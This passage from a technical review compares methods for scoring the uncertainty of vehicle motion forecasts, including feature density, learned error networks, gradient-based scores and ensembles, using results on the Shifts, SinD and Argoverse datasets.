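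score = −log (φ₁N(h; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + φ₆N(h; μ₆, Σ₆))

where φ is the weight of each Gaussian, μ its mean and Σ its covariance. The score is high where there are few training scenes.

The feature score, like the predictor's training loss, is the NLL of a mixture. It depends on how common the scene's features were in training and not on the actual future, so the vehicle can calculate it immediately. At the T-junction in scene A, the score is low because such scenes are common, even though the car's turn is hard to predict.

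Like the Posterior Network's evidence, the feature score could flag the truck in scene C, which is much further to the right of its lane than any recorded car. The tram in scene B is harder to detect. The encoder receives each road user's position, velocity and acceleration, and whether it is a vehicle or a pedestrian, but not its length. This detector therefore could not distinguish a 30-metre tram from a car that moves the same way.

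Wiederer and colleagues tested the score on Shifts, a dataset of 600,000 scenes that Malinin and colleagues built from drives by Yandex's test fleet. The AUROC for telling shifted scenes from familiar ones was 0.568. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 10% of familiar scenes would catch only about 15% of shifted ones. Even this result involved some tuning, since they chose the number of Gaussians, six, that worked best on a validation set containing shifted scenes.

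The result also depends on how the predictor was trained. Retraining it with every standard deviation fixed at 1 metre raised the feature density's AUROC to 0.593.

### Distance-aware networks

An encoder learns to keep features that help predict the training scenes. It may therefore give an unfamiliar scene the same features as a familiar one, and then no density score could distinguish them. Distance-aware networks reduce this risk by limiting how much each layer can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs.

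They usually do this with residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. Spectral normalisation scales down the layer's weights so that the corrections for two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most c × d, where c is below 1. The outputs x + g(x) are then between (1 − c)d and (1 + c)d apart, so different inputs cannot get identical features. The guarantee weakens with depth, since ten layers with c at 0.5 could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

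Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021), in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*, describe a related method that took second place in a competition on the Shifts data. Their spectral-normalised Gaussian process keeps a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer instead of one fixed value for each weight. It converts a scene's features into a list Φ of 2,048 cosines, and its uncertainty score is

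U = ΦᵀΣΦ

where Σ is the covariance of the last layer's weights, given the training scenes. Each training scene reduces the variance in the direction of its own Φ. Suppose there are only two directions, both with a starting variance of 10, and 1,000 training scenes all have a Φ of length 1 in the first direction. In a simple version of the method, the variance in that direction falls to 1 / (0.1 + 1,000), or about 0.001, and the other stays at 10. The recorded futures do not appear in this calculation, so a common type of junction gets a low score however varied the turns are.

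Their network is only partly distance-aware. It has a single spectral-normalised layer after an encoder trained in the ordinary way. That layer limits how much the distances between its inputs can grow but not how much they can shrink, and it cannot restore information the encoder has discarded.

There is only weak evidence for Pustynnikov and Eremeev's conclusion that their model can detect out-of-distribution scenes. Their entry had an AUROC of 0.540 on shifted scenes on the competition's leaderboard, and Wiederer and colleagues measured 0.526 when they applied the method to HiVT. The method was much better at ranking errors, possibly because the features formed separate clusters for stationary cars, cars going straight and cars turning. A score that is low for stationary cars and higher for turning ones will rank errors fairly well without indicating whether a scene is new.

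Suk and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via a Single Inference from a Single Model*, use spectral normalisation and residual connections throughout their network. The network predicts a car's speed in steps of 1 metre per second and its change of heading in steps of 5 degrees, up to 2 seconds ahead. They fit one Gaussian to the features of each speed class and each heading class, then measure model uncertainty from the resulting density. They measure data uncertainty from the entropy of the class probabilities.

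They trained the network in a simulated town in CARLA and used a simulated motorway as the shifted environment.

| Method | Shift AUROC, speed | Shift AUROC, heading | Time for ten vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.034 s |
| Ensemble of eight, variance | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.111 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout, variance | 0.492 | 0.546 | 0.735 s |

The near-perfect AUROC is probably due largely to the choice of environments. The motorway had a higher speed limit, and the network received each car's speed as an input, so a simple speed threshold might also have done well. New cities and wet roads in Shifts are much harder to recognise from the way cars move.

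Entropy had an AUROC of 0.900 for finding wrong speed classes and 0.971 for wrong heading classes, about the same as the ensemble. The results support using feature density to recognise a new environment, but Suk and Kim do not report how well it finds wrong predictions.

### Learning the error directly

The second detector of Wiederer and colleagues is a small network that estimates the forecast's error from the same 128 features. They first train the predictor and freeze it, then calculate the weighted ADE of each forecast against the recorded trajectory. They train the small network to output the logarithm of that error.

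The small error network can learn which kinds of scene the predictor handles badly, whatever the reason. If the predictor often ranks the wrong maneuver first at one type of junction, the weighted ADE there is large, and the error network can learn to output a high value there even if the predictor's standard deviations are small.

Because the target is the logarithm of the error, the output for a group of similar scenes corresponds to the geometric mean of their errors, which gives less weight to rare large ones. Suppose forecasts in one group of scenes are off by 0.5 metres half the time and 8 metres the other half. The ordinary mean is 4.25 metres, but the geometric mean is 2 metres. A scene with a steady error of 3 metres would rank as more uncertain, although its average error is smaller and the occasional 8-metre error may well matter more for driving.

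The table compares five scores for the same HiVT predictor on the Shifts test set. The retention area uses the weighted ADE, and the last column shows this area as the improvement score, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for the ideal order.

| Score | Shift AUROC | Retention area (m) | Improvement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned error | 0.523 | 0.232 | 0.88 |
| NLL under the predictor's own output | 0.503 | 0.244 | 0.84 |
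| Spectral-normalised Gaussian process | 0.526 | 0.265 | 0.78 |
| Average confidence of the trajectories | 0.546 | 0.440 | 0.28 |
| Feature density | 0.568 | 0.440 | 0.28 |

Learned error is the best signal for ranking forecasts, but it is close to useless for recognising shifted scenes. Feature density recognises shifted scenes best but ranks forecasts poorly, so Wiederer and colleagues run both detectors and keep their scores separate. Together the detectors add 0.14 milliseconds per forecast, or about 5%, far less than an ensemble would.

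If a predictor already has well-trained standard deviations, adding a network to estimate its error raises the improvement score by only 0.04 over using the predictor's own output. The "NLL" in the second row does not use the actual future, so it measures only the spread of the forecast.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Cross-Dataset Performance in Trajectory Prediction*, Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues (2022) proposed another score based on output spread, for predictors that produce a heatmap of where a road user may end up. Wiederer and colleagues describe the score as the integral of the heatmap, calculated from a single network. This can work only if the heatmap's values do not have to add up to one, since the integral would otherwise always be the same. A heatmap with equally high peaks on both branches of a fork would have about twice the integral of one with a single such peak. The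 score would therefore be high at an ordinary fork, and it could not separate two scenes with the same heatmap, such as A and B.

Learned error works in familiar scenes because training gives the error network many examples of the predictor's errors. It is not guaranteed to work in unfamiliar scenes, because the network's loss covers only training scenes. In the small T-junction network, the top-ranked turn is wrong for 50% of cars in the middle of the lane and 12% of cars a metre to the right. An error network that extends this pattern would estimate a 1% chance of error for the truck in scene C, although the forecast there is wrong.

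Even so, learned error can carry over to moderately different scenes. On the Shifts test set, its retention area was 44% of the area expected for a random order in the shifted part and 43% in the familiar part. The average weighted ADE was only 20% higher in the shifted scenes, so the new cities and weather may have been similar enough to Moscow on a dry day for the learned pattern to hold. This result is therefore little evidence of how well learned error would work for trams or vehicles under tow.

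Wiederer and colleagues used a version with fixed standard deviations to compare their method with the competition entries. In this version, learned error had an area of 2.21 under the corrected NLL, against 2.62 for Pustynnikov and Eremeev's Gaussian process. But its underlying predictor also had a lower average error, at 11.95 against 15.60. The two areas are 37% and 34% of their respective random areas, so on this measure the Gaussian process ranked its own predictor's errors slightly better.

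### Training uncertainty to follow the error

Instead of adding an error network, a developer can change the predictor's training so that its own uncertainty follows its errors. Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, add a second loss to the NLL. It sorts the forecasts in each training batch into four groups:

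| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Low error** | LC | LU |
| **High error** | HC | HU |

The aim is to have every forecast in LC or HU, so the added loss is

L = −log ((n_LC + n_HU) / (n_LC + n_LU + n_HC + n_HU))

where each n is a weighted count for one group. Plain counts would change in jumps and give training no gradient to follow, so each forecast contributes an amount that varies smoothly within its group. With certainty c between 0 and 1 and error a, a forecast in HC contributes tanh(a) × c and one in LC contributes (1 − tanh(a)) × c. Forecasts in the two uncertain groups use 1 − c instead of c. The certainty comes from the log-likelihood that the model gives its trajectory. On Shifts, an ADE above 1.6 metres counts as high and a certainty above 0.6 counts as certain.

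Suppose a batch contains two forecasts, both with a certainty of 0.9, and one has an ADE of 0.4 metres and the other 4 metres. After the paper's scaling halves the errors, the accurate forecast contributes 0.72 to LC and the inaccurate one 0.87 to HC, so the loss is −log(0.72 / 1.59), or 0.79. If the certainty of the inaccurate forecast falls to 0.5, the forecast moves to HU and the loss drops to zero. The loss therefore separates accurate from inaccurate forecasts, but it doesn't reward the correct order within each group, so a 2-metre error and a 20-metre error could have the same certainty without penalty.

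Kose and colleagues found that this loss alone made the forecasts worse, so they also tried multiplying n_LC by three to put more weight on accurate, certain forecasts. The table shows both versions for one of the two predictors they tested on Shifts. The last column gives the retention area as a share of the area for a random order.

| Training loss | Weighted ADE (m) | Retention area (m) | Share of random area |
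|---|---|---|---|
| NLL only | 1.48 | 0.416 | 0.56 |
| With alignment loss | 1.88 | 0.355 | 0.38 |
| With alignment loss, LC weighted by three | 1.46 | 0.330 | 0.45 |

The unweighted version ranks its own errors best, but its average error is 27% higher, which the paper describes as "slightly higher". A planner would gain little from knowing which forecasts are bad if the training that made this possible also made so many of them worse. The weighted version is the better choice because its forecasts are slightly more accurate than those from ordinary training and it ranks its errors clearly better.

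For the same predictor, the weighted version raised the AUROC for detecting errors above 1.6 metres from 0.756 to 0.811 on familiar scenes, but only from 0.817 to 0.833 on shifted ones. The correlation between uncertainty and error rose by similar amounts, from 0.476 to 0.557 on familiar scenes and from 0.529 to 0.624 on shifted ones. As with learned error, these gains on mild shifts do not guarantee gains on scenes unlike the training data.

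The method also needs settings that suit the predictor, including both thresholds and the weight of the added loss (200 in these tests). Kose and colleagues chose the thresholds by training for a few epochs without the added loss, then examining the errors and likelihoods. A new version of the predictor could need different values.

### Forecasting the past

A vehicle can also test its network on movements it has already observed. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, turn this idea into a detector for a finished predictor:

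1. Split the road user's observed track in half. In Shifts, the track lasts 5 seconds and has 25 points, which gives 12 points and 13.
2. Add points by interpolation until the first half is as long as the encoder's usual input, and the second half as long as its usual forecast.
3. Freeze the encoder and train a new decoder to forecast the second half from the first, using the mixture NLL.
4. In use, forecast the second half of each new track and calculate the NLL of what the road user actually did.
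5. Calculate the gradient of this NLL with respect to the inputs of the decoder's last layer. The score is the length of that gradient, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared components.

The gradient measures how strongly the loss would change if those inputs changed. The vehicle doesn't update any weights, and the original forecast stays the same. Interpolating half a track to the full number of time steps makes every car appear to move at about half its speed. The new decoder can learn to allow for this, but the frozen encoder receives slower tracks than those it was trained on.

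This kind of test could work for the towed pickup in Phoenix, because a forecast of the pickup's last few seconds would probably have been wrong in the same way as the forecast of its next few. It would be less useful for the car that stopped in Las Vegas.

De Vita and colleagues tested the score on Shifts using Wiederer and colleagues' encoder. They also trained networks to reconstruct the whole past track or to fill in randomly hidden points. They then compared the loss with gradients taken at three places. The table gives the AUROC for recognising shifted scenes.

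| Task | Loss value | Gradient at last layer | Gradient at features | Gradient for all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the track | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.563 | 0.573 |
| Fill in hidden points | 0.490 | 0.505 | 0.561 | 0.575 |
| Forecast the second half | 0.510 | 0.713 | 0.602 | 0.587 |

Their main result is an AUROC of 0.710, compared with 0.568 for feature density. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a threshold that flagged 10% of familiar scenes would catch about 31% of shifted ones, twice as many as feature density. Both tests use the same labels and encoder, so ordinary scenes labelled "shifted" cannot fully explain the weak result for feature density. The encoder's features evidently contain information about the shift that the fitted Gaussians do not capture.

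The loss value did no better than guessing at this task, but it may still be useful for finding bad forecasts, which is a different test. *Bridging the Gap Between Multi-Step and One-Shot Trajectory Prediction via Self-Supervision* (2023) describes a predictor that forecasts in successive segments and calculates a reconstruction error for each. On inD, a set of drone recordings of German junctions, the study sorted forecasts by this error and checked how much minADE grew from one segment to the next. In the quarter with the lowest reconstruction error, more than 60% of first-segment forecasts fell in the lowest of four bands of error growth, compared with the roughly 25% expected if the two were unrelated.

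### Why the gradient can differ from the loss

De Vita and colleagues argue that a gradient contains more information than the loss because it also reflects how the network represents the scene. The table shows one way this can happen, using a forecast with a single Gaussian in one coordinate. It gives the NLL without its constant and the size of the NLL's gradient with respect to the predicted mean, which is the error divided by s².

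| Forecast of the past | s (m) | Error (m) | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, with a typical error | 4 | 4 | 1.9 | 0.25 |
| Narrow, with an error almost twice s | 1 | 1.94 | 1.9 | 1.94 |
| Very narrow, with a typical error | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.9 | 4 |
| Very wide, with an error twice s | 10 | 20 | 4.3 | 0.2 |

The top two forecasts have the same loss, but the gradient is almost eight times as large for the overconfident one. If shifted scenes tend to produce overconfident errors, the gradient can reveal those scenes when the loss does not. This is only part of the explanation, because the actual score also depends on the weights of the last layer and on gradients with respect to the standard deviations and mode probabilities.

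The bottom two rows show the weakness of such a score. The forecast that was off by 0.25 metres, exactly the expected error, has the largest gradient, and the one off by 20 metres has the smallest. A large s shrinks the gradient, just as it slows learning in hard scenes during training with the NLL. If the new decoder outputs a large s in unfamiliar scenes, those scenes may get lower scores than familiar ones.

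### Which direction means danger

De Vita and colleagues observed such a reversal on the Argoverse 1 dataset. They created each shift by removing one kind of movement from the training data, retraining HiVT and treating the removed movement as out-of-distribution. The table compares the gradient score with the best of three detectors that use the retrained model's features.

| Removed from training | Best feature-based AUROC | Gradient AUROC |
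|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 0.610 | 0.713 |
| Left turns | 0.552 | 0.703 |
| Top speeds above the median | 0.708 | 0.792 |

Shifted scenes had larger gradients than familiar ones on Shifts, but often had smaller ones on Argoverse. When their gradients are smaller, a detector gets an AUROC above 0.5 only if it treats a small gradient as the warning sign. If it scores 0.713 that way, treating large gradients as the warning sign would give 0.287 and flag mostly familiar scenes.

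Testers can find the right direction because they know which scenes are shifted, but a developer has to choose it before the vehicle encounters such scenes. The Argoverse figures therefore probably overstate how well the score would work on the road. The results also varied more between training runs on Argoverse than on Shifts.

De Vita and colleagues suspect that training converged poorly because they had removed so many trajectories, which left the loss high. The speed test, for example, removes about half of the data. This explanation is compatible with the effect of a large s, because a decoder that fits its training data badly tends to output larger standard deviations. If they are right, the direction might be more reliable for a predictor trained on a full dataset, but they did not retrain with more data or measure s to check.

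The direction was stable in a simple traffic simulator called Highway, where they used the score to warn of collisions by a learned driving policy. They trained the forecasting network only on drives without collisions and calculated the score one second before each impact. The AUROC was 0.961 at intersections and 0.958 at roundabouts, compared with 0.643 and 0.851 for a network that reconstructed the track. Both networks reached 0.999 in merging scenarios. The test set contained 1,000 safe drives and 1,000 collisions, so these results don't show how often the alarm would sound in ordinary driving, where collisions are very rare. They also concern failures of the driving policy, and a motion predictor can forecast badly without causing a collision.

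A developer could avoid choosing a direction by flagging both unusually small and unusually large gradients, and could set both limits using only familiar scenes. But keeping the same number of false alarms would require each limit to be more extreme, so a shift that moved the scores only slightly would be harder to catch.

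## What tests show about which score detects which failure

The best score depends on the kind of failure. To choose among these scores, a developer needs tests that run several of them on the same forecasts. Malinin and colleagues published such a test in 2021 for trajectory errors and scenes that differ from the training data, and Shao and colleagues ran one in 2023 for wrong maneuvers and trajectory errors.

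### Wrong maneuvers at one junction

Shao and colleagues built GRIP+++, a predictor that assigns a probability to each of their four maneuver classes, then forecasts a separate trajectory for each. It uses 3 seconds of past movement to forecast the next 3 seconds, with two positions per second. They trained five copies on SinD, a dataset of 13,248 tracks of road users, from trucks and buses to bicycles and pedestrians, at a junction with traffic lights in China. The table shows the AUROC for detecting when the top-ranked maneuver is wrong.

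| Score | Ensemble of five | Single networks | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.918 | 0.858–0.867 | 0.912 |
| Total entropy | 0.911 | 0.863–0.871 | 0.912 |
| Average member entropy | 0.903 | – | 0.909 |
| Mutual information | 0.864 | – | 0.911 |
| Evidential uncertainty u | – | – | 0.910 |

If the scores of right and wrong forecasts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 10% of the right forecasts would catch about 75% of the wrong ones using the ensemble's largest probability. That share would be about 60% using either a single network's largest probability or the ensemble's mutual information, which measures how much its networks disagree. For catching wrongly predicted maneuvers, running five networks and using only their disagreement therefore has no advantage over using one network's largest probability.

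Mutual information does badly here because many wrong maneuver predictions occur where the networks agree, as at the ordinary T-junction in scene A. The largest probability directly reflects the chance of a mistake, but its lead over entropy is too small to rely on. Entropy was ahead by about 0.004 in each of the five networks tested alone.

Most of the ensemble's advantage came from averaging its members' entropies. The average entropy reached an AUROC of 0.903, compared with at most 0.871 for any single network, and including disagreement raised it only to 0.911. The correlations on nuScenes showed a similar pattern. The comparison isn't exact, because each AUROC measures detection of its own predictor's mistakes, and the ensemble and the single networks make different ones.

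The evidential network ranked its mistakes almost as well as the ensemble, in a single run. All its scores performed about equally, so splitting its uncertainty into data and model parts gave no advantage on this test. But it made more mistakes, and ranking them better than the single networks did was not enough to make up for this. With the largest probability as the score for every model, 2.2% of the maneuvers it kept were wrong, averaged over the whole cut-off curve, compared with 1.1% for the ensemble and 1.8–2.1% for the single networks. Shao and colleagues suspect that the penalty in the evidential loss made the classifier less accurate.

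### The same predictor at two new junctions

Shao and colleagues then ran the ensemble, without retraining, at two other junctions with traffic lights, VA in Bulgaria and GL in the United States.

| | SinD | VA | GL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total entropy | 0.318 | 0.299 | 0.429 |
| Average member entropy | 0.250 | 0.199 | 0.280 |
| Average mutual information | 0.068 | 0.100 | 0.148 |
| Wrong maneuvers among those kept | 1.2% | 2.2% | 9.1% |
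| AUROC of total entropy | 0.911 | 0.914 | 0.792 |
| AUROC of mutual information | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.752 |

The fourth row is again an average over the cut-off curve, this time with total entropy deciding which forecasts to remove.

The networks disagreed more at VA, the Bulgarian junction, than at SinD, the junction in the training data, but each was more certain on average. The increase in certainty outweighed the increase in disagreement, so total entropy fell. A developer relying on total entropy alone would have judged VA slightly easier than SinD, although the share of wrong maneuvers was nearly twice as high. Mutual information, which measures the disagreement between networks, rose by about half at VA and more than doubled at GL, as a measure of unfamiliarity should.

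But these figures are averages over whole test sets. An average can rise because a few forecasts have very high scores or because most have slightly higher ones, and a difference that shows up across thousands of forecasts may be too small to detect in any one of them. Shao and colleagues do not report an AUROC for distinguishing the new junctions from the old one, so their results do not show how reliably mutual information would flag an individual unfamiliar scene.

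Mutual information responded most clearly to the new junctions, but at all three junctions it was also the weakest of the ensemble's four scores for finding forecasts of the wrong maneuver.

Detection remained good at VA but not at GL. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a total-entropy threshold that flagged 10% of correct maneuver predictions would catch about 73% of wrong ones at SinD and 45% at GL. The detector was therefore weakest at GL, the junction where wrong predictions were most common. Shao and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores could generalise to larger shifts, which fits the results at VA much better than those at GL.

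### How far off the trajectory is

For trajectories, Shao and colleagues measure how far apart several predicted positions are. At each time step they fit a Gaussian to the positions and calculate its entropy,

H = 1 + log 2π + ½ log |Σ|

where Σ is the covariance of the positions. The score is the average of H over the six time steps. They calculate it in two ways:

- **Spread among members** compares the five networks' trajectories for the same maneuver.
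- **Spread among maneuvers** averages the five networks' trajectories for each maneuver, then compares the four averages.

The table shows improvement scores on SinD. A score of 0 means a random order, and 1 means the ideal order. The columns use the smallest error among the five networks' trajectories, their average error, and the error of their averaged trajectory.

| Score | Smallest ADE | Average ADE | ADE of the average |
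|---|---|---|---|
| Spread among members | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Spread among maneuvers | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Total entropy of the maneuvers | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Mutual information of the maneuvers | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Disagreement is the best score here, though it was the worst for detecting wrong maneuvers. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that model uncertainty has more potential for detecting failures than uncertainty in the road user's movement.

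But the study calculated both the spread among ensemble members and the errors under the true maneuver, which a vehicle does not know when it makes the forecast. Suppose a car turns left and the ensemble ranks going straight first. The test uses only the five left-turn trajectories. If these are accurate and close together, the forecast counts as accurate with low uncertainty, even though the planner received going straight as the most likely maneuver. The scores of 0.73 to 0.81 therefore show how well disagreement predicts the position error once the maneuver is known. On the road, the software would have to use the top-ranked maneuver or weight all four by their probabilities, and the study reports results for neither approach with GRIP+++.

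The same choice puts the maneuver scores at a disadvantage. Entropy is high when the predictor is uncertain which maneuver will follow, but the test supplies the correct maneuver and so removes that source of error. An improvement score of 0.46 is therefore not evidence that entropy is poor at detecting the errors a planner would face.

The spread among maneuvers, which a vehicle can calculate, reached 0.64 to 0.69, surprisingly high for a score that compares a road user's options with each other. Speed may explain this, because the four options of a fast car end farther apart than those of a pedestrian, and fast cars also tend to have larger prediction errors. Shao and colleagues likewise suggest that scores calculated from trajectories reflect speed and acceleration. They did not test speed on its own, so it is unclear how much information the spread adds beyond speed.

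Another weakness of the entropy formula is that it depends on the area the predicted positions cover. If the networks predict the same lane for a car but different speeds, the positions form a thin line. With a standard deviation of 4 metres along the lane and 5 centimetres across it, H is 1.23. A round cloud with a standard deviation of half a metre in every direction has an H of 1.45, so it counts as more uncertain. A score based on the longest direction of the spread would rank the thin line as more uncertain.

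At the new junctions, the spread among members still ordered the errors well, with improvement scores of 0.66 to 0.74 at VA and 0.62 to 0.75 at GL. But the forecasts were much worse. The smallest ADE of the kept predictions, averaged over the whole curve, was 0.12 metres at SinD, 0.21 at VA and 0.41 at GL. A vehicle that rejected the same share of forecasts at each junction would therefore accept much larger errors at GL, even though the ranking there was nearly as good.

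### Why the score works for one predictor and not another

In the same 2023 study, Shao and colleagues applied their trajectory scores to two existing predictors on nuScenes, Trajectron++ and PGP. Trajectron++ learns a set of high-level behaviours and samples trajectories from them. PGP, which was also in the nuScenes correlation tests, led the dataset's leaderboard on almost every measure when it came out. The trajectory scores do not use the true maneuver, so a vehicle could calculate them. The table shows the improvement scores.

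| Error | Trajectron++, one network | Trajectron++, ensemble | PGP, one network | PGP, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minADE | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| minFDE | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| ADE of the most probable trajectory | – | 0.84 | – | 0.39 |
| Average ADE of all trajectories | 0.91 | 0.92 | – | – |

Across all the errors they tried, Trajectron++ scored between 0.68 and 0.92 and PGP between 0.23 and 0.39.

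To forecast motion, PGP samples routes through the map's lane network, draws random numbers to vary the motion along each route, groups the resulting trajectories with K-means clustering, and outputs only the cluster centres. Shao and colleagues suspect that both the random numbers and the clustering degrade the uncertainty score.

Clustering can hide how common each future is. Suppose PGP samples 100 trajectories at a fork whose branches end 20 metres apart. If 95 follow one branch and 5 follow the other, the standard deviation of their endpoints is 4.4 metres. If they split evenly, it is 10 metres. In both cases, clustering them into two groups gives one centre on each branch, and the standard deviation of the two centres is 10 metres. A score calculated from the centres alone is therefore the same for a car that will almost certainly take one branch and for a car that could take either.

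PGP draws its random numbers from the same normal distribution in every scene, so some of the spread in its output may come from this noise, regardless of how hard the scene is to predict.

To reduce the effect of clustering, Shao and colleagues pooled the trajectories of all five PGP networks and clustered them once. The improvement score for minADE was 0.26, compared with 0.24 for a single network and 0.27 when they clustered each network's trajectories separately and averaged the scores. Pooling reduced the errors slightly.

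Differences in how the two predictors were tested may explain part of the gap between them. The average minADE was 0.38 metres for Trajectron++ and 0.95 metres for PGP, which would be odd if both had the same task, given PGP's place on the leaderboard. Shao and colleagues kept each predictor's original design and training, so the forecasts may have covered different lengths of time or different road users.

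The highest scores for Trajectron++ also result partly from how the error is measured. They use the average error of all the sampled trajectories, which is high whatever the outcome if the samples are widely scattered, because they can't all be close to the true position. If half the samples end 10 metres to the left of the true position and half 10 metres to the right, the average error is 10 metres even though the forecast is centred on it. The results for minADE and for the most probable trajectory are better evidence that the score finds bad forecasts.

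### Shifts: useful for errors, close to guessing for new cities

The Shifts motion-prediction scenes last ten seconds each and come from six places. In the standard split, Malinin and colleagues train on 388,406 dry-weather scenes from Moscow. The evaluation set has 26,865 more dry-weather Moscow scenes and 9,939 shifted scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including some in rain, sleet and snow.

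Their 2021 baselines adapt Robust Imitative Planning to forecast other vehicles, using one of two kinds of network. The first, behavioural cloning (BC), is a simple recurrent network that outputs a Gaussian for each step. The second, the Deep Imitative Model (DIM), outputs a more flexible distribution. Both produce an uncertainty score in the same way:

1. Each network in the ensemble generates ten trajectories.
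2. Every network calculates the log-likelihood of every trajectory, including those from the other networks.
3. The software averages these values over the networks and keeps the five trajectories with the highest averages.
4. It averages the five values and reverses the sign.

The result mixes the spread of each network's predictions with disagreement between networks. Step 3 also discards some of the disagreement, because it favours trajectories to which all the networks assign high probability.

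The table shows the results on the evaluation set. The fourth column gives the retention area for the weighted ADE divided by the area expected for a random order, and lower is better.

| Predictor | Weighted ADE, familiar (m) | Weighted ADE, shifted (m) | Share of random area | Shift AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, one network | 1.10 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.528 |
| BC, five networks | 1.03 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.521 |
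| DIM, one network | 1.55 | 1.88 | 0.57 | 0.518 |
| DIM, five networks | 1.42 | 1.75 | 0.55 | 0.509 |

The scores ranked errors usefully but were hardly better than guessing at detecting a new city or bad weather. Using five networks did not improve detection of these shifts. Adding dropout to the BC networks, together with a rule that gives more weight to disagreement, gave the highest AUROC of any baseline for detecting shifts, but it was only 0.545. The same rule without dropout lowered the AUROC from 0.521 to 0.514.

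The scores identified bad forecasts nearly as well in shifted scenes as in familiar ones. With five BC networks and the corrected NLL as the error, the retention area was 32% of the random area in familiar scenes and 35% in shifted ones. A score could therefore be used to find many of the bad forecasts in Tel Aviv even though it barely distinguished scenes there from familiar ones.

Malinin and colleagues suggest that data uncertainty may be high in all the scenes, which would hide any extra uncertainty from the shift. They favored scenes that the fleet's own predictor got wrong, which probably made the Moscow scenes harder than ordinary driving there and may have contributed to this.

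The size of the shift is another likely reason. With five BC networks, the weighted ADE was 26% higher in the shifted scenes, a small difference compared with the range of errors within any one city. If the logarithms of the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the shifted errors were 26% larger throughout, a score equal to the actual error would rank forecasts perfectly by error but have a shift AUROC of only 0.57. To detect shift very well on data like these, a score also needs information about where the scene came from, which may explain why the later gradient score reached 0.71 on the same labels.

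The error ranking is less impressive because many of the vehicles were stationary. Malinin and colleagues count 433,576 stationary tracks in the evaluation data and 413,920 moving forward, with far fewer turning or reversing. If half the vehicles were stationary and their forecasts had almost no error, a score that only separated stationary vehicles from moving ones would have half the area of a random order. The baselines achieved about that for the weighted ADE. The five BC networks did clearly better on the corrected NLL, so their score evidently did more than separate stationary vehicles from moving ones. Results for moving vehicles alone would show how much more it did.

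### Why the best score depends on the question

The weather part of Shifts gives a clearer comparison because Malinin and colleagues measured disagreement separately there. They trained ensembles of ten models, built from decision trees instead of neural networks, to predict precipitation type and air temperature. The training data came from tropical, dry and mild climates, and the shifted test data came from snowy and polar climates later in the year. Higher is better for both measures in the table.

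| Task and score | Error: area under F1 curve | Shift AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation, largest probability | 0.582 | 0.662 |
| Precipitation, total entropy | 0.579 | 0.668 |
| Precipitation, mutual information | 0.570 | 0.834 |
| Temperature, total variance | 0.524 | 0.660 |
| Temperature, variance between members | 0.498 | 0.783 |

Disagreement was much better at detecting shift, while total uncertainty was slightly better at detecting error. Shao and colleagues' maneuver test showed the same trade-off, with mutual information rising most clearly at the new junctions but being the worst at ranking mistakes.

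A hypothetical test of 1,000 forecasts shows how this happens. Of these forecasts, 800 are easy, and 8 of the easy ones fail. Another 150 are at familiar junctions where a car is equally likely to turn either way, and 75 fail. The last 50 are in unfamiliar scenes, and 20 fail. Three idealised scores each equal 1 in the scenes they flag and 0 elsewhere.

| Score flags | AUROC for failures | AUROC for unfamiliar scenes |
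|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes only | 0.58 | 1 |
| Even junctions only | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The first score, which behaves like an ideal measure of disagreement, finds every unfamiliar scene but misses 83 of the 103 failures because most failures happen at familiar junctions. The third score, which behaves like total uncertainty, is the best at finding failures, but the 150 ordinary junctions count as false alarms when the aim is to find unfamiliar scenes.

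The mix of scenes also matters. With 500 unfamiliar scenes instead of 50, and the same failure rate in them, the AUROC for failures would rise to 0.72 for disagreement and fall to 0.60 for data uncertainty. A test set with many unfamiliar scenes can therefore make disagreement look like the better failure detector, even though data uncertainty would do better in ordinary driving.

This arithmetic leaves out the size of the errors. An AUROC counts a wrongly predicted turn the same at walking pace as at 40 mph, but a retention curve gives more weight to the larger position error. Retention curves therefore favour scores that measure spread in metres, as in the trajectory tests on SinD.

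Disagreement might not detect new cities as well as it detected new climates in the weather tests. The climate shift was more severe, judging by the models' loss of accuracy, and the motion baselines never used disagreement as a separate score.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies each address part of this question. De Vita and colleagues (2026) compare their gradient score with the Shifts baselines using the figures published in 2021, so they don't check those earlier results. The comparison covers only shift detection, not error ranking.

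Marvi and colleagues (2025) compared error ranking on Argoverse 2, a much larger dataset than SinD, with 250,000 scenes and 763 hours of driving. Relative to its own errors, the ensemble ranked forecasts slightly worse than a single network under minADE and slightly better under the weighted ADE. Averaging five networks clearly helped to find wrong maneuvers at one junction, but it does not necessarily help to rank position errors.

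An ensemble can still improve forecasts in rare scenes. On Argoverse 2, *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) found little difference in overall accuracy between most of its combinations of predictors, but combining all three predictors reduced errors in the hardest cases by about 10%. This result concerns accuracy, and the study's evidence on failure detection is mainly examples where the predictors disagreed.

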